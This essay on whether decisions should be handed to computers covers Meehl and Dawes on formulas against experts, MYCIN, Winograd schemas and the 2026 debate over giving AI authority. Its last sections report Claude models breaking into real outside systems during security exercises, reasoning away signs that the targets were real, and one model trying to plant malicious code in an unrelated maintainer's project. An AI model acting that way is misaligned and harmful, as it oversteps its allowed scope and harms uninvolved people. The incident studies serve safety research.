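John McCarthy thought the critics had claimed more than computer science could support. In a 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents anyone from verifying even the most complex program. Verification might take great effort and a long time, he added, and ordinary debugging would need a simulated environment. He left open whether the radars and weapons would work.

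McCarthy was right that there is no such law. Parnas had argued from experience, and he could only predict that twenty more years of research would not change matters. But McCarthy's simulation would have to include the enemy's decoys, and the designers would know no more about them when writing the simulation than when writing the program.

In its report that December, the panel that Parnas had left agreed that one huge, centrally controlled program was a bad idea, and blamed designers who chose the weapons first and left the software until last. It proposed many small groups of weapons that would fight with little coordination. Engineers could then test one group and infer how the rest would behave, and losing a few groups would not disable the others.

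This deals fairly well with the size of the software but is less convincing about surprises. Parnas had seen systems keep working after partial failures only when, among other things, the failures were unlikely and statistically independent. A hundred groups running similar software might all misidentify the same new decoy at the same moment.

Supporters could also say that Parnas judged the system by too strict a standard. He measured it against Reagan's promise to make missiles obsolete, but a defence that stopped only some missiles might still discourage an attack, because the attacker couldn't tell which would get through. That argument is reasonable, but it supports a different goal from Reagan's. A shield that fires by mistake also does less harm than a missile force that does, so Wiener's warning applies more strongly to launch-on-warning than to the system Parnas refused to work on.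 The United States never built the full shield, so neither side's prediction was tested.

### Military decisions in November 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

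Bessent's wording would also permit a good deal of what Wiener and Smith feared. An officer with thirty seconds and a single screen is involved in the decision, but can do little except accept what the screen shows. The officers of June 1980 needed a second source of data and several minutes, and a promise of human involvement guarantees neither. (How well people supervise machines when they do have the time is a separate matter.)

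*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

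## The case for letting computers decide

Moor thought that most people who argued over which decisions to give to computers had skipped the factual question of how well a computer would decide compared with whoever decides now. When he published his paper in 1979, psychologists had been studying that question for decades and had found that experts did poorly in the comparison.

### Competence as a matter of fact

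Moor held that how well a computer can do any intellectual task is an empirical question on which people can gather evidence, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match humans. This put him at odds with enthusiasts such as Simon and Newell, who had announced in 1958 that machines would cover the whole range of human problems "in the visible future", and with critics such as Dreyfus, who thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor's example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. Only evidence of its performance could show that it was an expert on certain families of molecules, even by the standard of the best chemists, but a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

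The right evidence of competence depends on how clear the standards are. Dreyfus had used a bet on a horse race to show how much a program would miss, and Moor also used one, to show that this might matter little. A bet has a clear result, so a bettor who regularly picks winners is competent even if he can't say how he does it. Nobody can count a professor's correct grades, so a sceptical colleague has to ask the professor to justify them one at a time. Moor put MYCIN in this group with less clear standards, since experts disagree about the right drug in some cases, and noted that the program could give reasons for its decisions.

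Moor's argument is easier to accept for the horses than for the grades. A clever professor can defend a bad grade, and a program might too. Moor partly allowed for this when he wrote that looking inside a program helps in practice, because one that generally performs well may still have hidden bugs.

Moor's reply to Weizenbaum relies on the same distinction. Weizenbaum had said that a computer would always judge people on unacceptable "bases", and Moor asked what the word meant. If it meant the computer's internal workings, Moor answered that we already accept other people as competent without knowing what goes on inside their heads. If it meant the reasons a computer could give, he answered that nobody can know beforehand that they will be bad. He wrote that a computer could conceivably support its judicial sentences with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He also thought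 that calling computers outsiders to human life confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone born there, and a computer that can't catch an infection may still treat infections well.

This refutes Weizenbaum's claim that the bases of a computer's decisions must "always and necessarily" be unacceptable. It is weaker against his moral argument, which allowed that the answers might be correct. The infection is also a convenient example, because whether a drug kills the bacteria doesn't depend on how the illness feels to the patient, whereas a fair prison sentence may depend on what prison is like.

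Moor also thought that people who favored letting computers decide should give a computer's decision no weight until someone had rigorously tested the computer at that particular job.

### Three rules Moor rejected, and one he kept

Suppose a computer passes the test. Moor considered three rules that would still forbid it some decisions, and found a counterexample to each.

1. Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make life worse however well it chose. But if a computer's medical decisions would save many lives, that outweighs the pleasure people take in making those decisions themselves.
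2. Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Some factory work and long space flights are so boring or dangerous that sparing people the job may be worth some loss of competence.
3. Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Suppose computers drive cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than people do, and the accident rate soars whenever a passenger takes over. There is then a good moral case for not letting passengers take over.

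The car example matters most because many critics treated the power to override as the minimum that people should keep. The example leaves open who holds that power. Passengers could be barred from grabbing the wheel while the government could still order the whole fleet off the road, and Moor's position depends on the government having that power. He thought people had a continuing responsibility to ask whether a computer was competent and why it was better to use one, and asking has little point if nobody can act on the answer. He worried that economic pressure would discourage people from asking.

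Moor accepted only one limit, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which come first. We judge every other decision by these goals, so if a computer changed them, we would have nothing to judge the change by. He gave the example of a computer that promotes the welfare of computers at the expense of people. He thought the limit would exclude very little, since people rarely change their basic goals.

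Moor's limit on what computers should decide may exclude more than he thought, because a formula that combines several aims has to rank them. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a survey from the same year as Moor's paper, describes a case in which the Denver police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop a person from shooting back, and opponents said it caused worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The formula picked a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

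People chose the goals in Denver, as Moor wanted, but the equal weights settled a priority that the politicians had been unable to settle. The choice of weights made little difference in this case, because all but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, and any weighting would have picked one of the eight. Weights matter a great deal in a parole formula, which has to balance the harm of keeping a harmless man in prison against the harm of releasing a dangerous one.

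### Formulas against experts

The evidence on competence goes back to *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl asked whether experts or fixed formulas make better forecasts from the same information. Forecasting by formula is called mechanical prediction. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) explains that Meehl restricted the question to cases with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. Meehl thought open-ended questions still needed a clinician.

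The earliest study Meehl found was of parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as whether he had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess then compared a cutoff of ten points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were correct for 85 and 80 percent of the men they expected to keep parole, and for 30 and 51 percent of the men they expected to violate it. The cutoff was correct for 86 percent of the men it predicted would keep parole and 51 percent of those it predicted would violate it. It narrowly beat the better psychiatrist on the first measure and tied on the second, but it gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists had been allowed to answer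 "uncertain".

Many psychologists thought it was a mistake to apply group statistics to individuals. Gordon Allport argued that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. He thought the delinquent's future depends on the pattern of his own life, and that anyone who knew all the causes could predict it perfectly. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good answer to the similar complaint that every patient is unique. If that rules out statistics, he said, it also rules out learning from experience, because a doctor's past patients were unique too.

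Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, showed how crude a formula could be and still win. Statisticians normally choose the weights that fit past cases best. Dawes put every fact on the same scale, as a distance $z$ above or below the average, and simply added:

$$s = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n$$

He tried this on graduate students in his own department, using their test scores, their college grades and how selective their college was. The table gives the correlations between forecasts and results for four of the comparisons he reports. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect forecast and 0 a useless one.

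| What was forecast | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois judges | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon judges | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .48 | .38 |

The Oregon result is weaker than it looks. The judges were the admissions committee, which had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate its correlation. The outcome being predicted was also itself the faculty's opinion. But the other rows support the same conclusion, and so does a study of bank lending. Forty-three loan officers looked at five financial ratios for 60 firms and judged which half would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly.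 Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities would have classified 80 percent correctly, and only nine officers did better than that.

Dawes's explanation was that people, especially experts, are good at picking out what matters in a case but bad at combining that information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. These ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

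The exact weights matter little. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, the totals $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still have a correlation of .80. Weights fitted to a sample also reflect chance patterns in it, and Dawes thought they needed 15 or 20 cases per fact to do better than equal weights.

The formula's correlation was about .4 and the committee's about .2, a difference one dean dismissed by writing that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16 percent of the variation between students and the committee for 4 percent, and asked why anyone thought the rest could be predicted. When others said he had used poor judges, he answered that critics had had 25 years to find better ones.

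The largest survey, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behaviour in 2000 and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. An earlier summary by Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gives the number of studies as 136. In Recht's breakdown, formulas were clearly better in 46 percent, the two methods were about equal in 48 percent, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6 percent, or about eight studies.

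An expert often does as well as a formula, but a formula is cheaper, and a lender with a million applications only needs it to match the expert. Papert's remark about Dreyfus's intelligent human turned out to apply quite widely, because the real judges also missed a great deal.

These findings are consistent with Winograd's complaint, which was about what happens before a formula adds up the facts. Dawes agreed that a formula can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for. Somebody had to see that a biopsy showed a certain feature and write it down. The studies support giving computers the last step of a decision, once the facts are on file.

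### A blind test of MYCIN

The program MYCIN recommended drug treatments, a task that takes more than adding up a few numbers. An earlier test of its advice had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew who had given which advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blinded test. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries. For each case, the researchers added the treatment the patient had received, put all ten prescriptions in a standard format, and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere, who did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

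Evaluators found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists, 57.5 percent for the treatments patients actually received, and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover an infection that later proved treatable. The other prescribers did so seven times, including five times in a single case of tuberculous meningitis, where the subtle clue was a week of headaches before admission. Doctors forget things, just as Winograd worried programmers would, but a rare disease stays in a program once someone has added it.

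The best Stanford specialist got 62.5 percent, only two fewer favourable ratings out of 80 than MYCIN, so it is safer to say that MYCIN did as well as the specialists than that it did better. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that ten cases are very few. The evaluators disagreed so much that even the top score left a third of the ratings unfavourable. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rejected penicillin alone because they wanted to add a second drug.

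The test also began with a summary written by a person who had already dealt with questions like "Is the patient eating?" Nobody tested what MYCIN would have done with a hurried doctor typing at the bedside. Still, this is the kind of evidence Moor asked for, and it favored the program in a field where critics had said judgment was essential.

### Professor Glotz's broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose the records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The formula doesn't account for the injury and still gives 90 percent, while anyone who has seen the cast will put the chance near zero. Recht explains that Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things. Dreyfus's horse with the allergy and the hole in the roof that explains Winograd's puddle are also examples of relevant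 facts that a formula can leave out.

The obvious policy is to use the formula and let people override it when they know better. The trouble is that an override can create a mistake as well as correct one. Take a yes-or-no forecast, and suppose that a person overrides the formula in $k$ cases, in a fraction $f$ of which the formula was wrong. The number of correct forecasts changes by

$$kf - k(1-f) = k(2f - 1)$$

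This is positive only if $f$ is more than one half. If a formula is wrong in 20 percent of all cases, the person has to find a group of cases in which it is wrong more than half the time to do any good.

Suppose a parole board uses such a formula for 1,000 prisoners and it gets 800 right. For ten of the others, an official knows a decisive fact, such as a crippling illness, and correctly reverses the forecast, which raises the total to 810. The official also has a strong feeling that the formula is wrong about another hundred men. The feeling has some basis, because the formula is wrong about 35 of them instead of the usual 20. But reversing all hundred forecasts corrects 35 mistakes and makes 65 new ones, so the total falls to 780, fewer than the formula got right on its own.

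People find this hard to accept because a strong feeling can seem as convincing as a decisive fact to the person deciding. Meehl's answer was to count how often a clinician has been right when saying that a case is different. If that record is worse than the formula's, we should ignore the clinician.

Dawes had some evidence that departing from a rule does harm. Researchers derived formulas that imitated experts' past forecasts, then compared each formula's accuracy with that of the expert it imitated. The formulas were usually more accurate. They outperformed 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis, and every judge tested at the University of Illinois. Each formula used the expert's own weights but left out the variation from case to case, so on balance that variation was making the expert less accurate.

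However, these experts saw only the facts that the formula had, so they had no chance to discover anything like a broken leg. The studies show that people shouldn't second-guess a formula by rereading the same file, but not what happens when a parole officer visits the prisoner and learns something new. A sensible rule would let people report new facts that someone else can check, but discourage them from reversing a forecast because of a feeling. If the same kind of fact keeps turning up, somebody can add it to the formula.

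Institutions don't always compare error counts, though. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried a formula for diagnosing psychosis that had done better than clinicians, then dropped it because it made obvious errors. It probably did, but people remember a mistake that any clinician would have avoided, and nobody notices the larger number of mistakes the formula prevents.

The arithmetic also gives every mistake the same weight. If the errors an official prevents by overriding the formula are a hundred times worse than those the official causes, overriding is worthwhile even when the formula is wrong in only one case in a hundred. That is why the officers at the missile warning centres were right to look for a reason to doubt their screens, even though the same habit would make a loan officer worse at the job.

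### Recht's rigged game

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts nearly all of this evidence but thinks it proves less than people suppose. He says the comparison was rigged because Meehl scored forecasts by their average success.

His argument runs as follows. Put everybody with the same file into one group, and say that a fraction $q$ of the group goes on to violate parole. Since their files are identical, they all get the same forecast $p$. If $S(p, y)$ is the penalty for forecasting $p$ when the outcome is $y$ (1 for a violation, 0 for none), the average penalty in the group is

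$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

The best forecast is the one that makes the average penalty smallest, and it depends only on $q$ and on the penalty used. With a common penalty, $S = (p-y)^2$, the best forecast is $p = q$. So if 30 out of 100 men with the same record violated parole, the best forecast for each of them is 0.3, whatever else is true of him. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the method of scoring determines the best method of deciding. He thinks it would be odd if statistical methods did not do best in a contest with statistical rules.

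The derivation is correct, but it describes the best possible rule, which nobody knows until they have seen the outcomes. It doesn't imply that adding up 21 facts will come close to that rule, or that a psychiatrist with twenty years of experience will fail to. An expert who had learned the right rates could have matched the formula every time, and experts roughly matched it in about half the studies. Researchers had to run experiments to find out that experts so seldom beat the formula.

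Recht is more convincing about what the contest leaves out. It needs outcomes that someone can record and facts that a machine can read. A parole officer might ask what would help a man stay out of trouble, which isn't a forecast. Recht adds, rightly, that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. But a less accurate parole board also keeps more harmless men in prison, and they care about their own cases too.

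He also lists drawbacks that a comparison of accuracy doesn't measure. Formulas become outdated as the population changes, and medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. Practitioners who constantly defer to a program can lose their skill. That loss ought to worry supporters of formulas more than anything else he says, because Dawes's formulas depend on experts to choose the facts and record them, and will eventually get worse if the experts stop practising.

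*Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, Rushton's piece on Recht's later book, gives Recht's test for when machine learning will be good at recognising patterns. There should be a stable rule to find, no known way to program it by hand, plenty of data and computing power, and low stakes if the machine makes an error. Predicting the shape of a protein meets all these conditions. Recht and Moor disagree about the stakes. Moor thought high stakes could be a reason to hand a decision to a computer, because a better record saves the most lives in those cases. Recht sees them as a reason for caution, since an average hides the rare disaster. Both considerations are real, and which one matters more depends on whether the machine's rare errors are worse than the ordinary errors people make.

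Recht uses driving as an example of human superiority, and that claim can be checked. Rushton says that self-driving cars remain expensive and confined to a few places, which is a reason to compare accident records in those places. This comparison has become a standard example in a much larger argument.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that AI executives were arguing over how much authority to give AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. The reasoning is much like Moor's. Supporters argue that if AI turns out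 to be clearly better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, withholding control from it would make no sense and might even be wrong. They point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once statistics show the cars are safer.

Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei spoke in favour of letting AI make the decision when people's lives or safety depend on it. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued in public for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

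Executives at other companies had been defending human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that some who expect a handover think it is good and others don't. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines, though he has also backed technology to boost the human brain so that people keep an advantage.

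Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* in Newsweek, quotes him as saying that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought more freedom for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save a lot of lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop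 some uses to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

He accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

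Amodei separates governing from completing a task, much as Moor separates setting basic goals from pursuing them, but their reasons differ. Moor argued that computers should not set basic goals because people would then have no standard for checking the results. Amodei appeals to legitimacy, which would be a reason to oppose an AI government even if it ruled well. His position is therefore closer to Weizenbaum's than his remarks about safety-critical cases suggest.

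The executives seem to agree on more than they admit. Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei rejects that too. They could still disagree about a good deal short of such a handover. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles "derived from human values". A computer could handle the whole task of handing out money, but deciding what to reward in people also means deciding which goals come first, the one thing Moor would not have let a computer do.

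## Do today's language models defeat the argument from language?

In 1991, Winograd thought programs could not be left to decide because they missed what words meant in a particular situation. None of the executives who argued in November 2026 about handing authority to AI said that people should stay in charge because AI misreads sentences, which was close to Winograd's main reason. In Boston Review (2024), Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, looked back at critics of this kind, some of whom had taken pleasure in explaining why AI would never succeed. He wrote that their position "seems in crisis" because generative AI works on principles far removed from the ones they attacked.

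The argument from language is that whoever decides a case must understand what the words mean in that case. Programs don't, so a program shouldn't decide without a person to check it. If programs now do understand, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. Weizenbaum would have barred a program from judging even if it gave every defendant the right sentence, and Wiener's machine could still do damage if it knew exactly what its owner meant. Better language understanding therefore removes one reason for oversight but not these two. The remaining questions are how much of Winograd's complaint the new models have resolved and whether all of it was about language.

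### The councilmen and the demonstrators

The best-known test of this question grew out of Winograd's pair of sentences about the councilmen, the demonstrators and the permit. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain what a reader must know to tell who "they" are. A council that fears violence has a reason to refuse a permit, while demonstrators' fear of violence rarely gives the council such a reason. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" are the demonstrators, because advocating violence would give the council a reason to refuse them.

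Around 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed turning such pairs into an exam for machines, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Some plainly unintelligent chatbots had won contests of that sort. In Levesque's exam, the machine gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and a question with two possible answers. In his most famous example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the machine has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

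The pairs make it difficult for a program to score well by using a shortcut. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other. It will therefore score 50 percent, the same as guessing, while people score around 95 percent. Any other shortcut that ignores the changed word does no better than guessing.

Levesque also ruled out pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. He rejected one in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant in one version and carcinogenic in the other, since pills can't be pregnant. Another rejected pair had a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, which a program could solve merely from how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together.

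Ernest Davis, who designed the challenge with Levesque and Leora Morgenstern, wrote most of the early schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The work was slow because English speakers have strong habits in how they interpret pronouns, and these can override common sense. If the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", most readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although the council would make much more sense. So people don't rely only on knowledge of the world to interpret these sentences either.

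### How the test fell

For some years, computers did badly on Winograd schemas. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score better than chance to 2018. The other results come from Kocijan and colleagues.

| Date | Sentences | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems at a competition | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 from the original schemas | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of these | 72.5% |
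| November 2019 | the same 273 | 90.1% |

The 2016 score was 35 out of 60, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most of the other entrants that year had given their systems the particular facts needed for the published examples, and those systems did no better than chance on new examples. This would not have surprised Winograd, because the programs had the same gap of anticipation: their makers had supplied the background one piece at a time.

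The systems that made the breakthrough in 2019 were language models. They had learned from large collections of text, and their makers then trained them further on sentences like those in the test. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built the one that scored 72.5 percent. In 2011, another researcher had told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources would probably solve the challenge.

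Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could tell which kind of pen the toy box was in, except by a trick that would fail on the next example. The models of 2019 may have relied on a trick, but they got nine examples out of ten right.

Davis and Morgenstern, who wrote the 2022 account with Kocijan and others, still concluded that solving the schemas was no substitute for common sense. One reason was that some schemas were easier than they looked. Trichelair and colleagues had found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved from simple word patterns. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people speak of repairing roofs much more often than of repairing trees. Elazar and colleagues blamed the high scores on leftover clues like this, lax marking, and answers that had appeared in the huge training texts. When they corrected for these, the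 scores dropped significantly. Even when models picked the right answer, they often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this. He wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow kind of sentence and make no progress on the problem of understanding.

These are good reasons to distrust the score, but weaker reasons to think that the models lacked common sense, because a model can have common sense even if the test of it is flawed. Kocijan and colleagues had separate evidence that the models lacked it, since language models of the time often produced nonsense. That was fair evidence in 2022, but models have improved so much since then that it is limited evidence about current ones, and whether they can do work that people will pay for is a better guide.

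### What "eating" means now

Of the failures Winograd described, blindness of representation was the most directly about language, and language models have weakened his argument about it the most. His expert system had one symbol, EATING(x), which two rule writers had used in different senses. A language model has no such symbol. It processes the word along with the text around it, and if that text mentions yesterday's operation, the model can interpret the doctor's question as being about whether the patient has had any nutrition by mouth. Nobody has to define the word first, which avoids the regress in which each definition needs another. Minsky's picture of meaning as a network, in which each part gives some meaning to the others, now looks closer to the truth than it did in 1982.

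Today's models still miss what the text leaves out. Suppose the record says that the patient is eating but not that she is being treated for anorexia. The nurse at the bedside knows about the treatment, but the model has only the record. A good model might respond with a question, as SHRDLU did when it was unclear which pyramid the user meant. But SHRDLU could count three pyramids in its store, whereas nothing in the hospital record shows that the treatment is missing. A consultant reading the same record in another building would have the same trouble, so the problem is now mainly incomplete records, which a better understanding of English can't fix.

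### Paid work

Winograd also expected programs to do well only in narrow domains, where people had already fixed the meanings. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests a much broader range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that somebody had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

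A score that rises more than sixteenfold in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with a limit built into the technique. SHRDLU couldn't have attempted any of these projects. The claim that computers are confined to small, tidy domains was fair for expert systems, but it is now wrong about AI in general.

At 41.3 percent, though, a client who accepted every result without checking it would still get work below a professional's standard more than half the time. That is an ordinary reason to check the work, and it may not hold for long.

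The index has less bearing on Winograd's worry about "correct answers to irrelevant problems", because by the time a project reaches a freelancer, a client has decided what is wanted and written it down. Suppose a clinic that is about to close orders a handsome leaflet about its services. An agent that produces the leaflet as well as a professional would rightly count as a success, because the index measures delivery. But like Holt's chess player, who made an excellent move in a burning house, the agent would have done well at a task that no longer mattered. Decisions about people can also go wrong when someone chooses the task, as when a tax office decides which returns are worth auditing.

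### A drill that was real

The gaps of anticipation have changed the most. Winograd's example was an expert system that met a combination of events nobody had written rules for. Language models don't depend on such rules, and they cope with many situations that no one planned for. Anthropic published an assessment of how they fail in September 2026.

It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises with fictional targets. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. No designer had meant to put a model in that position, so the incidents are good examples of unforeseen situations.

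An old expert system would have carried on because it could not detect that anything was odd. These models had plenty of signs that the systems were real, and they sometimes mentioned them, but then mostly explained them away. In the case that worried the company most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 kept describing what it encountered as part of a simulation and went on doing harm.

Ignorance doesn't account for this. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence on its own, away from the task, they were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic had said in July that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted having made such strong claims about what they believed on the basis of what they wrote. (How far anyone can trust a model's written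 reasoning is a large question of its own.)

Two of the other cases went differently. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It later realised the mistake and stopped, but on most replays it did not. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but considered it a legitimate target because it could be reached from the exercise and had the same name as the fictional one. This is rather like the trouble with "eating", since the word in the instructions fitted two things and the model picked the wrong one without checking.

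In the models' defence, they had been told that everything was simulated, and security exercises do contain many convincing fakes. A person with the same briefing might have been slow to doubt it. Anthropic also points out that the models ran without its products' safeguards, that they never strayed from their assigned task, and that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after writing that the setting was simulated. This time that was true, so nobody can be sure how they would behave outside a simulation.

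Part of the gap that Winograd described is now in the testing of models rather than in their programming. Anthropic released one model without testing it on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permissible solution. It has since added one. The company expects that other gaps remain in its tests, but it can't list them because it hasn't thought of them, just as whoever wrote the rule about acid spills hadn't thought of leaking roofs.

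### Saying that it is harmful, and doing it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had its own incident in July 2026, during another cybersecurity test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the project of a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute then studied how this model and others behaved in simulations of the same situation.

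Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often carried out the attack in circumstances where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm a real person. With more evidence that the maintainer was real, it gave that answer more often but did not attack any less often. Even when its notes on the task included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

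Six of the seven models in this comparison, from two companies, had the same gap between what they said and what they did. For three of the six, the gap was clear only with certain wordings of the question. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. It also reasoned more often that it might be in a test of its conduct, so the result may be due to better values or to a better ability to recognize tests.

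The study covers only cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence of how far it applies elsewhere. Within that limit, it seriously weakens an assumption shared by the critics and many of their opponents, who argued over whether a machine could understand a situation but wrote as if one that did would act sensibly in it. The models in the study understood their situation adequately, as far as questions can reveal, but did not act sensibly.

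A defender of Winograd could deny that this counts as understanding. On his account, somebody who says that an action would hurt a person takes on a commitment, and if they then do it anyway, they either didn't mean what they said or have broken that commitment. If a model commits itself to nothing by what it says, perhaps it has only produced the sentence that fits the question. That view is reasonable, but it makes little practical difference here, because somebody has to watch what the model does either way. If the model understood, then understanding isn't enough to make it safe to leave alone. If it didn't, then a machine can seem to understand in every conversation and still lack the understanding that matters.

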